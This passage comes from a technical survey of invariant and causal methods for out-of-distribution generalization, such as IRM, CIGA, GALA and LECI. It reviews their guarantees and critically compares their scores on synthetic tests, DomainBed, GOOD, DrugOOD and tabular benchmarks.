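Gui and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, where only the environment influences the spurious subgraph, the true split is the only one that meets both conditions. Under FIIF and PIIF, the true spurious subgraph is related to the label, so the second condition is too strict. In these cases, LECI has to satisfy the first condition and make the rest of the graph as uninformative about the label as possible.

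The proof for FIIF and PIIF starts from the claim that every part of the spurious subgraph G_s depends on the environment. If so, a selected subgraph that is independent of the environment lies entirely inside G_c, and the remainder contains all of G_s. Adding parts of G_c to the remainder can only add information about the label, so the remainder is least informative when it contains none of them. A remainder that contains some may be equally uninformative, for instance when G_s already determines the label in training. The ordinary classification loss, which LECI also minimizes, can break such ties by favouring a more predictive subgraph.

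The opening claim can fail even with perfect environment labels. In a graph version of Colored MNIST with a balanced label, the functional group might disagree with the label in 25% of the graphs, and the scaffold might disagree with it in 10% or 20%, depending on the environment. Each type of scaffold still makes up half of the graphs in both environments, so the scaffold alone meets LECI's first condition.

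LECI's second criterion then selects the wrong part, the scaffold. In the pooled data, the part left over provides 0.39 bits about the label if LECI selects the functional group, but 0.19 bits if it selects the scaffold. Testing whether the scaffold is independent of the environment within each class would reveal the problem, but LECI's condition does not separate the classes.

The source of the environment labels also matters. If environments differ in the number of atoms, molecules with large functional groups will tend to fall into the environments with large molecules. The functional group is then not fully independent of the environment, so the first condition excludes part of what LECI should keep.

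LECI enforces its conditions with reversed gradients, as DANN does. One network is trained to predict the environment from the selected subgraph, another is trained to predict the label from the rest of the graph, and the selector is trained to make both fail. The theory assumes that the two networks are optimal for the current selector, but the selector changes throughout training. Gui and colleagues therefore start with the reversed gradients at zero and increase them gradually. LECI can also use an adversarial network to remove environment information from the node features before selecting a subgraph, because removing edges would not remove a shift that affects every node.

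### Recognizing a subgraph in unfamiliar surroundings

All these methods also require the selector to find the functional group in new molecules. A graph network decides whether to keep a bond based on the atoms within K steps of it. Near the edge of the functional group, this neighbourhood includes part of the scaffold, so a new scaffold may create a neighbourhood that did not appear in training.

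Gui and colleagues give conditions under which the selector still works. The neighbourhoods of bonds in the invariant subgraph must have the same support in training and test data, and K must be large enough to cover the whole invariant subgraph. The selector must also distinguish any two different neighbourhoods. A small K makes overlap more likely but may not cover the functional group. As K grows, the condition approaches support overlap for entire graphs, which would rule out new scaffolds.

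Chen and colleagues identify a related limit for CIGA. If the network cannot distinguish G_c from G_c with a spurious part added, the selector cannot isolate G_c. Their theorem is about the best possible selector and does not show that a particular graph network can represent it.

### Clusters in place of recorded environments

*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) can use clusters of similar graphs instead of recorded environments. Unlike recorded environments, these clusters add no information to the pooled data, because they are computed from the graphs themselves. In the two-piece example, clustering would produce the same groups whether A or B was the invariant piece, so the clusters could help only if a further assumption linked them to the spurious piece.

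## Experiments on data with a known causal model

Nobody knows for certain which SCM produced a collection of photographs or molecules, so researchers also test methods on data they generate from an SCM they choose. They then know which features are invariant and can compare a method's score with its entry under "SCM support".

Such an experiment can show whether training on a finite sample gets close to the solution that a theorem describes. It cannot refute a correct theorem about exact solutions and unlimited data, show which SCM a real dataset follows, or show how well a method works with spurious features that nobody designed. The outcome can also depend on how misleading the spurious features are, which the researcher chooses. In the 2025 experiments, feature matching did much better than ERM under one setting of the colour error rates and worse under another. In the 2026 simulations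 of Zhou and colleagues, success depended on how much the environments differed.

Most of the scores below date from 2021 to 2023 and come from linear models or small networks. They provide evidence about training objectives but little about the abilities of current models.

### Two versions of Colored MNIST

The original Colored MNIST follows PIIF. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the colour is a noisy copy of the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added three versions in which the spurious correlation comes from selection bias, a hidden common cause, or a hidden common cause together with the original mechanism. IRM did much better than ERM on every version except the one with selection bias, where the two were about equal.

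This matches their theory. If the expected label given the input is the same in every environment, as it is with selection bias, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need similar numbers of examples. With hidden causes or effects of the label, ERM stays biased no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models with enough environments, IRM gets within a distance proportional to √ε of the right predictor, where ε is the slack allowed in its constraint, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε².

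Ahuja and colleagues turned the version with selection bias into a ten-digit task that follows FIIF. Each digit has its own colour. In one training environment every image has its digit's colour, and in the other 90% do and the rest have a random colour. At test time all the colours are random. The table shows test accuracy, and its last column is for a model trained on images whose colours are unrelated to the labels.

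| Version | SCM | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Unrelated colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two classes | PIIF | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Selection bias, ten classes | FIIF | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 99.0% |

At first sight, these results match what one would expect from the SCM column. The invariance penalty helps under PIIF, the bottleneck helps under FIIF, and IB-IRM does well on both.

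The results in the first row depend on how the researchers chose the penalty strengths, which was by using validation images from the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues had done. With validation images from the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. This is because colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average in the training environments and the digit only 75%, so validation accuracy favours settings that rely on colour. IRM's theorem does not involve test data, but IRM needed test data to succeed on the dataset most often used to illustrate it. IB-ERM's 50.2% is about what a constant prediction would score, so it does not indicate partial success.

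In the second row, the choice of validation data made little difference, because shape predicts the digit better than colour does even in training. This row does not test the case in which IB-ERM has a guarantee and ERM lacks one, which requires spurious features to leave their training range. About 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have the colour of a different digit, so if the random colours come from the same ten, every combination of digit and colour occurs in training. With such joint overlap, Ahuja and colleagues' theory also gives ERM and IRM a guarantee. The low scores of ERM and IRM therefore reflect a failure to learn from rare examples. The bottleneck reduced this failure, but both bottleneck methods remained 27 points below the model trained with unrelated colours.

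### The linear unit tests

When an algorithm fails on images, it is unclear whether the objective or the network is at fault. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), who included three of IRM's inventors, therefore built small problems for linear models in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. Each problem has five invariant and five spurious dimensions, with 10,000 training examples per environment. At test time, the researchers shuffle the spurious features among the examples so they no longer help predict the label.

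- Example 1 is a regression problem under PIIF. The invariant features are causes of the label and the spurious ones are effects.
- Example 2 is the cow and camel problem under FIIF. In the first three environments, the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time. The animal features are on a scale 100 times smaller than the background features.
- Example 3 is a classification problem under PIIF, like the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The spurious features separate the classes widely, but in a different direction in each environment. The invariant features separate them narrowly, always in the same direction.

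Each example also has a "scrambled" version in which a fixed rotation mixes all ten inputs. For every method, the researchers tried 20 random settings, kept the one with the lowest validation error in the training environments, and repeated the whole process 50 times.

Ahuja and colleagues ran their methods on these tests. The table gives the mean squared error for Example 1 and the share of wrong classifications for the others. The oracle is ERM trained on data with shuffled spurious features.

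| Test | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (PIIF) | 3 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Example 1 (PIIF) | 6 | 33.7 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
| Example 2 (FIIF) | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 (FIIF) | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 (PIIF) | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 (PIIF) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

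The scrambled versions gave similar results, which means that the methods did not depend on finding the invariant features in separate inputs.

IRM did better on Example 1 than its theorem guarantees. With ten inputs and a representation of rank one, the theorem requires more than 19 environments, but IRM closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle with only three. The errors are higher at six environments because the added environments have random noise levels, some of them very high. The noise in the label also varies between environments, so *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) leaves out Example 1. Its method requires the whole distribution of the label given the invariant features to stay the same, while IRM requires this only of the average.

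In Example 2 with three environments, the bottleneck methods made almost no errors and the other two did badly, as Ahuja and colleagues had predicted. IRM's error of 0.45 is exactly that of a rule that uses only the background. Shuffling again produces no new kinds of example, because training already contains some cows on sand and some camels on grass. A rule without training errors would therefore also be right at test time. Aubin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small scale of the animal features, which a model can use only with very large weights that gradient descent is slow to reach. The success of IB-ERM therefore fits Ahuja and colleagues' result about training speed better than their theorem about spurious features that move outside their training range.

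### Tuning, optimization or too little data

IRM's error of 0.48 on Example 3 with three environments is expected. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions, and this example has five spurious dimensions. With six environments, the smallest number that meets this condition, IRM's error fell to 0.14. This is still far from the oracle's 0.01, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.18.

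IB-IRM's error of 0.43 in Example 2 with six environments is harder to explain with theory. Under FIIF, the right predictor satisfies the invariance constraint in any number of environments, so adding three more should not increase the error.

Too little data is an unlikely cause in either case. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, ran Examples 2 and 3 again with 2 to 10 environments and the same 10,000 examples in each. The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

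1. Average the inputs of all positive examples in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ, and remove them from the data. Under the Gaussian model these are the spurious directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

Six averages are enough to identify five directions, and the method matched the oracle in Example 3 once there were more than five environments. In Example 2 it needed only a few. The samples therefore contain enough information to match the oracle, although the method must also be given the number of invariant dimensions. A second version compares covariances instead of averages and needs only two environments, provided their spurious features have different amounts of noise. Example 3 keeps the noise constant, so Wang and colleagues modified it to test this version, which then matched the oracle with two environments.

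Tuning is a likely cause in Example 3. The invariant features misclassify about 1% of the examples, while the spurious features can often classify the examples in every training environment almost perfectly. This is true even with six environments, because for six random directions in five dimensions, there is a 31 in 32 chance that some single linear rule based on the spurious features gets the sign right in all of them, though sometimes by a narrow margin. Validating on data from the training environments therefore tends to select the wrong model, as in the original Colored MNIST.

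In Example 2, the validation data favour the right model, because a rule based on the animal makes no errors in training, while a rule based on the background does. IB-IRM with its invariance penalty turned off is IB-ERM, which had an error of 0.02, so good settings for IB-IRM exist, at least if the search range includes penalties close to zero. Either the 20 trials missed them or training with both penalties failed to converge to a good solution. De Bartolomeis found in *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* that better tuning alone lets established algorithms solve one of the original problems.

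*A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports from a controlled study that small changes to the optimal regressor can make IRMv1 unstable, and that it can then generalize worse than ERM. Aubin and colleagues add that a penalty based on training error, like IRMv1's, may accept spurious features when they fit the training data almost perfectly.

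### Motifs attached to base graphs

The usual synthetic test for graph methods is SPMotif, introduced in the work on DIR. Each graph consists of a motif, such as a "house" or a "cycle", attached to a larger base graph, and the label is the type of motif. In training, each type of motif occurs mostly with one type of base graph, so a network can classify most training graphs by the base graph alone. A parameter called the bias sets the strength of this correlation. Chen and colleagues added a shift in graph size to this dataset and built a harder "mixed" version in which the node features are also correlated with the label.

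The motif determines the label without noise, so SPMotif tests only the FIIF part of CIGA's "PIIF & FIIF" entry. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs. The average covers these four settings and two more with a bias of 0.60.

| Method | Structure, bias 0.33 | Structure, bias 0.90 | Mixed, bias 0.33 | Mixed, bias 0.90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
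| ERM | 59.5 ± 3.5 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 58.2 ± 4.3 | 41.4 ± 3.3 | 52.2 |
| ASAP | 64.9 ± 13.8 | 57.3 ± 14.5 | 66.9 ± 15.0 | 50.5 ± 4.9 | 60.7 |
| DIR | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 41.9 ± 9.4 | 67.3 ± 4.1 | 38.6 ± 5.9 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 57.2 ± 4.0 | 45.7 ± 4.9 | 58.2 ± 2.0 | 40.7 ± 1.9 | 52.1 |
| V-REx | 54.6 ± 3.1 | 48.9 ± 9.7 | 57.8 ± 5.9 | 43.3 ± 1.3 | 51.1 |
| EIIL | 56.5 ± 2.6 | 55.8 ± 6.5 | 53.9 ± 3.2 | 41.8 ± 5.0 | 52.7 |
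| IB-IRM | 58.3 ± 6.4 | 45.1 ± 4.1 | 57.7 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 3.7 | 51.1 |
| CNC | 70.4 ± 2.6 | 50.3 ± 10.7 | 65.8 ± 4.4 | 41.6 ± 1.9 | 59.0 |
| CIGA, version 1 | 71.1 ± 3.6 | 51.8 ± 7.3 | 74.4 ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 9.9 | 62.3 |
| CIGA, version 2 | 77.3 ± 9.1 | 63.4 ± 7.4 | 72.4 ± 4.8 | 54.3 ± 5.4 | 67.9 |

ERM reached 88.7% when Chen and colleagues shuffled the data so that training and test graphs followed the same distribution. The second version of CIGA beat every method from other groups in all six settings, but some of its leads were small compared with the variation between runs. In the mixed version with a bias of 0.90, it was 3.8 points ahead of ASAP, and both methods varied by about 5 points.

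ASAP is a graph network that selects important parts of a graph but has no objective for OOD generalization. It still came third on average, ahead of DIR and every method designed for vector data. Part of CIGA's advantage may therefore come simply from selecting a subgraph.

Chen and colleagues left GIB out after it converged poorly. Its entry in the ten-row table is "Yes, FIIF", so SPMotif was the natural dataset to test it on.

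### Random environments as a flaw in the comparison

Chen and colleagues divided the training graphs into environments at random for IRM, IB-IRM and V-REx, so the scores do not measure how well these methods work as proposed. Random groups all follow the same distribution, so a classifier that is optimal in one is optimal in all of them. IRM's constraint therefore excludes nothing, and its objective reduces to ERM's. V-REx penalizes differences in risk between environments, which are zero here apart from sampling noise.

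The averages fit this calculation, with ERM at 52.2%, IRM at 52.1% and V-REx at 51.1%. Random labels are therefore useless, as Chen and colleagues concede when they compare random partitions to ordinary mini-batches, the small samples used to train any network. Whoever generates the data could easily run a fairer test by producing training environments with two different biases and giving IRM the true labels.

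IB-IRM is a partial exception. Its guarantee under FIIF comes from the bottleneck, which needs no environment labels, so random groups should not have hurt it there. Its average of 51.1% is therefore better evidence of a weakness, though not of an error in the theorem, which covers only linear classifiers.

### Two-piece graphs

Chen and colleagues tested GALA on graphs that do follow PIIF, each made of an invariant piece and a spurious piece. They built four datasets with three classes each. In the column headings below, the first number is how strongly the invariant piece relates to the label in the pooled training data, and the second is how strongly the spurious piece does. "Selector with ERM" is a network that selects a subgraph, as CIGA and GALA do, but is trained with the ordinary classification loss.

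| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| IRM | 78.3% | 75.1% | 50.8% | 41.3% |
| IB-IRM | 78.0% | 73.9% | 50.9% | 42.1% |
| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% |
| Selector with ERM | 83.8% | 83.1% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| CIGA | 84.0% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 43.6% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Oracle | 84.7% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 78.4% |

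CIGA did well only when the invariant piece was the more reliable one, as the theory of its training loss implies. On the two datasets where this held, the selector with ERM scored within 0.2 points of CIGA, so almost all of CIGA's gain over plain ERM came from the architecture, not the contrastive loss.

GALA's large gains are in the other two datasets, where an assistant model trained by ERM should rely on the spurious piece, so GALA's comparison of graphs makes sense. GALA's accuracy did not suffer when the invariant piece was more reliable, although the comparison might then be expected to favour the spurious piece. But the accuracy of the selector with ERM was again within about half a point of GALA's, so these scores do not show that the comparison helped.

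A harder test would pair each dataset with its mirror image, in which the two pieces swap roles but the pooled graphs stay the same. No method can succeed on both without further information, such as environment labels or validation graphs from the test environment. GALA was not tested on such a pair, because none of the four datasets is the mirror image of another.

### Measuring whether trained models are invariant

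*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) measures calibration, which is a more direct sign of invariance than test accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If a binary classifier is perfectly calibrated in every environment, the average label at a given output is the same in all of them, which is the invariance IRM seeks. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, with larger bins given more weight.

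In Colored MNIST, a model that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is right 10% of the time in the test environment, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 75 points. A model that uses only the digit, with 75% confidence, has an ECE of zero in every environment, as does a model that ignores the image and gives each class a probability of 50%.

The trained models resembled the last of these. Yoshida and Naganuma compared ERM with IRMv1, IB-IRM and three other variants on Colored MNIST. IRMv1, IB-IRM and a Bayesian variant reached the higher test accuracies, but their confidence was close to 50%. Across methods, higher test accuracy came with lower training accuracy. During IRMv1's training, the two accuracies stayed roughly symmetric around 50%, whereas a model that had learned the digit would score up to 75% on both. The penalty had reduced the models' reliance on colour without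 making them rely on the digit instead.

The bottleneck gave better results. Strengthening it in IB-IRM improved both test accuracy and ECE on Colored MNIST, and brought the ECE in training and test environments close together. On another synthetic dataset, where the environments are rotation angles of handwritten digits, Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy to make the methods comparable. ERM, IRMv1 and IB-IRM all reached about 91% accuracy at the unseen angle, with an ECE of 5.3, 4.0 and 1.6 points respectively. Strengthening the IRMv1 penalty reduced the ECE further, but also sharply reduced accuracy.

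## Benchmarks on real data

Researchers can test whether methods with a "Yes" in the guarantee column predict better than others in unfamiliar environments, even without knowing the SCM behind the real data. Most methods with a guarantee have not clearly beaten well-tuned ERM. The exceptions depend more on the dataset and the tuning than on the guarantee.

### DomainBed and its three selection rules

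*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced the DomainBed test suite because earlier papers had compared algorithms with different datasets, networks and tuning. It tested fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets. Two contain altered handwritten digits, and the other five include PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and TerraIncognita (wildlife pictures from different camera sites). Each run held out one environment for testing. With 20 random settings per algorithm and three repetitions of the whole study, this came to 58,000 trained models.

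Someone then has to choose one of the 20 models, normally without data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-environment validation picks the model that does best on unused examples from the training environments. It assumes that the test environment resembles them.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation trains without each training environment in turn, and picks the settings that do best on the omitted ones. It assumes that all environments come from a common distribution.
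- Test-environment validation uses examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, and limited it to one check per setting.

The table shows average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets. CORAL is a method that aligns the correlations between features across environments.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
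| Training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Leave one environment out | 63.2 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 65.0 |
| Test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. CORAL was an exception in their own results, leading ERM by 1.8 points under the second rule, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any algorithm gained over ERM.

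Ties with ERM result partly from tuning. Many of the algorithms add a penalty to ERM's loss, and if tuning sets the penalty's weight near zero, the algorithm behaves like ERM.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Under the first rule, more than four fifths of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. On Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by 0.5 points when settings were chosen using the training environments and by 9.9 points when they were chosen using the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a selection rule as incomplete, because any rule depends on an assumption about how test data relate to training data.

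Researchers have since proposed other rules. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that choosing models by a measure of conditional independence worked better than choosing them by validation accuracy. When to stop training also matters. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways to choose the stopping point on 540 training runs, each with 51 saved versions of the model.

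### Pretraining and leaked test information

DomainBed's protocol is still in use, for example in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), which uses a ResNet-50 and training-environment validation. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8% on PACS, IRM 81.1% and CORAL 83.5%. Apart from the paper's own method, SAGM scores highest, with 86.4%. SAGM looks for solutions whose loss barely rises when the weights change slightly, so its advantage has little to do with causal assumptions. In the 2021 study, ERM scored 85.5% on PACS, which is 1.7 points above its score in the 2026 comparison and less than one point below SAGM's.

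Nearly all these networks were pretrained on other images, usually the ImageNet photo collection. Behnam and Wang show how much this can matter. When they froze the pretrained network, their method SaCRL improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset. When they trained the whole network and tested it on the photos in PACS, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They explain that these photos resemble ImageNet, so the pretrained network was already close to its limit.

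*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides DomainBed's images by how well they align with what the model learned in pretraining. CLIPood, one of the strongest methods it tests, reached 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on poorly aligned ones. Methods designed for domain generalization beat ERM by up to 10% on the poorly aligned images, so the training objective still matters after pretraining.

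Pretraining can also leak test information. If a web image collection contains many cartoons, cartoons are not a new environment for a model trained on it. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that such collections cover so many styles that they risk contaminating the tests. Leakage can also come from the benchmark itself. Earlier versions of a rotated-digits benchmark used the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a network could be trained on its test digits at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each angle its own digits.

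### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

ERM's strong results may also reflect what the benchmarks test. In many of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environments, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If a spurious feature's correlation with the label reversed at test time, models that gained accuracy by using that feature should do worse there. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) concludes that popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are meant to test, and that ERM leads because those shifts are missing.

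*Spawrious* (2023) describes every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST as a test of new domains, not of spurious correlations. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CNC, point out that domain features in such data do not themselves predict the class. For example, a sketch need not be more likely than a photo to show a dog, so a model may perform poorly on sketches without having learned a misleading shortcut.

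Harmful shifts can also be present but hidden, because a good average over a whole test set can coexist with failures on a recognizable part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets and found groups of related examples in which accuracy on the line breaks down.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) directly tested how much the shift matters by adding spurious correlations to clinical data. Specialized methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the added correlation was extreme and ERM did worse than chance after the correlation reversed. Even then, these methods performed far worse than a model trained on the unaltered data.

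### The guarantee column and scores on graphs

Chen and colleagues, who published the ten-row table, tested most of its methods on six more graph datasets. Three come from DrugOOD, a drug discovery benchmark that splits molecules by assay, scaffold or size. The other three are made by converting other data into graphs: two use sentences and one uses coloured digits. The table below adds an average that excludes the digits dataset. In the last column, a rank of 1 is best.

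| Method | OOD guarantee | Average of six | Average without digits | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Not listed | 54.33 | 62.41 | 6.00 |
| IRM | Yes | 57.69 | 62.91 | 4.50 |
| IB-IRM | Yes | 58.27 | 61.95 | 5.33 |
| EIIL | Yes | 57.20 | 62.63 | 5.33 |
| CNC | N/A | 53.56 | 61.85 | 7.50 |
| GIB | Yes | 47.11 | 53.45 | 10.00 |
| DIR | No | 51.51 | 58.71 | 9.33 |
| CIGA, version 1 | Yes | 56.19 | 63.47 | 2.50 |
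| CIGA, version 2 | Yes | 60.88 | 64.07 | 1.00 |

The guarantee column does not predict how the methods rank. GIB has a "Yes" but scored below DIR, which has a "No", and 7 points below ERM. The second version of CIGA also has a "Yes" and came first on all six datasets.

The six-dataset average is weak evidence because it mixes two metrics. On DrugOOD, Chen and colleagues measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Guessing scores 50%. On the other datasets they measured accuracy, where the score for guessing depends on the number of classes. A one-point difference therefore means different things on different datasets, and a dataset on which the methods differ widely dominates the average.

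Here that dataset is the coloured digits, also the least realistic of the six. Scores on it range from 10% to 45%, all worse than guessing because the task has two classes. The digits account for about four fifths of CIGA's lead over ERM. Without them, that lead shrinks from 6.6 to 1.7 points, and IB-IRM falls below ERM. IRM led ERM by 17.6 points on the digits even though Chen and colleagues gave it random environments, so invariance across real environments cannot explain IRM's lead.

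Ranks avoid the problem of units but don't show the size of the differences. On the three DrugOOD tests, CIGA beat ERM by 0.9 to 1.4 points. ERM trained on shuffled data, where training and test molecules follow the same distribution, scored 14 to 19 points higher than ordinary ERM. CIGA therefore closed 5% to 10% of that gap.

Chen and colleagues also tested shifts in graph size on four other datasets, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The two versions of CIGA averaged 0.29 and 0.27, compared with 0.20 for ERM and 0.12 for GIB. A method designed for size shifts reached 0.25. The first version of CIGA did slightly better than the second, reversing their order on the other six datasets.

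### Covariate and concept shift in GOOD

GOOD (graph out-of-distribution) is a benchmark from the group that developed LECI. It tests covariate shift and concept shift separately. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, as when the test molecules have new scaffolds. Under concept shift, that relation changes, as when a scaffold that was associated with active molecules in training no longer is in the test data.

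The table shows results from GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which averages ten runs per method. HIV contains molecules labelled by whether they inhibit the virus, and is scored by ROC-AUC. SST2 contains sentences labelled by sentiment, and is scored by accuracy.

| Method | HIV scaffold, covariate | HIV size, covariate | SST2 length, covariate | HIV scaffold, concept | HIV size, concept | SST2 length, concept |
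|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 59.2 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 59.9 | 80.8 | 71.8 | No valid result | 77.5 |
| GroupDRO | 68.2 | 57.8 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 72.5 |
| DANN | 69.4 | 62.4 | 80.5 | 71.7 | 65.2 | 74.1 |
| DIR | 68.4 | 57.7 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 68.0 |
| GSAT | 70.1 | 60.7 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 57.0 | 74.5 |
| CIGA, version 2 | 69.4 | 59.6 | 80.5 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 70.3 |

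Under covariate shift, the methods perform similarly, and many of the gaps between them are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain over ERM is DANN's 3.2 points on HIV with a size shift.

The methods differ more under concept shift, but their ranking changes between datasets. DIR and CIGA beat ERM by about 12 points on HIV with a size shift, but both do worse than ERM on SST2. IRM leads on SST2 by 4.5 points but has no valid result on HIV with a size shift because it underfitted the data. DIR, the method marked "No", has the highest score on HIV with a size shift but the lowest on GOOD's synthetic motif graphs with unfamiliar base graphs, at 40.0% against 63.8% for ERM.

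GSAT, a bottleneck method like GIB, has the lowest error of the listed methods in all four tests on ZINC, a set of molecules for which models predict a numerical property. On familiar kinds of scaffold under a concept shift, for example, its error is 0.107, compared with 0.130 for ERM. A bottleneck method can therefore do well on molecules, even though GIB scores poorly. The leaderboard has no CIGA results for this regression task.

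### What environment labels added

Gui and colleagues compared LECI, which uses environment labels, with methods that rely on other assumptions. The table groups these methods by whether they use the labels and shows only the best score in each group. The first three rows use synthetic or partly synthetic data.

| Dataset | ERM | Best other method with labels | Best method without labels | LECI |
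|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, new base graphs | 60.9 | 64.9 (IRM) | 62.3 (GSAT) | 84.6 |
| Motif, size | 56.6 | 55.9 (V-REx) | 51.9 (CIGA) | 71.4 |
| Coloured digits | 26.6 | 29.6 (IRM) | 35.0 (GSAT) | 51.8 |
| SST2 | 80.4 | 81.0 (CORAL) | 81.5 (DIR) | 83.4 |
| Twitter | 57.0 | 57.7 (IRM) | 57.2 (CIGA) | 59.6 |
| HIV scaffold | 70.4 | 72.3 (DANN) | 71.5 (CIGA) | 74.4 |
| HIV size | 57.3 | 62.1 (CORAL) | 62.6 (CIGA) | 65.4 |
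| DrugOOD assay | 72.2 | 72.7 (IRM) | 72.3 (GSAT) | 73.5 |

LECI came first in every row. Its lead over the next-best method was 15 to 20 points in the first three rows but only 0.8 to 2.9 points in the others. The use of environment labels does not by itself explain the lead, because IRM, DANN and the other methods that use them did about as well as methods that do not.

Gui and colleagues also trained LECI with some of its parts removed. In the test with new base graphs, the subgraph selector alone scored 58.4%. Adding the network that predicts the label from the rest of the graph raised this to 62.1%, adding instead the network that predicts the environment from the selected subgraph raised it to 64.0%, and adding both raised it to 84.6%. In the size test, the selector alone scored 65.2%, and adding either network without the other lowered the score. More than half of LECI's gain over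 ERM in that test therefore came from selecting a subgraph, which needs no environment labels.

On another synthetic dataset, LECI scored 77.7% under FIIF, 26 points ahead of the next method. Under PIIF, LECI scored 69.4% and IRM scored 68.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Gui and colleagues expected PIIF to be harder for LECI because the spurious subgraph is more closely related to the label there.

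CIGA's score depends heavily on tuning. The same version of CIGA scored 37.8% on motif graphs with new base graphs in the LECI paper and 67.2% on the current leaderboard, which uses larger ranges of settings. This 29-point difference is larger than LECI's lead over any competitor in the table's best-score columns.

The results of bottleneck methods are also unstable. With new base graphs, GSAT scored 62.3% in the LECI paper and 55.1% on the leaderboard. In the size test, it scored 50.0% in the paper and 60.8% on the leaderboard. However, its scores on both tests vary considerably between runs. GIB converged poorly on SPMotif, so its low scores on molecules may reflect poor training as well as a poor objective.

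### Causal predictors on tabular data

Tabular data allow a more direct test of causal features because their columns have meanings that people can assess. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, and used existing research to sort the columns by their relation to the label. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking were classed as "causal". Obesity was "arguably causal", because it raises the risk of diabetes but diabetes treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", meaning an effect of diabetes.

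In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were at least as accurate as models limited to causal or arguably causal columns, both in the training domains and in new ones, allowing for statistical error. Accuracy also fell at least as much for causal models when they were tested in new domains. In seven tasks, the models limited to causal columns often did little more than predict the more common label. In all five tasks with anti-causal columns, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

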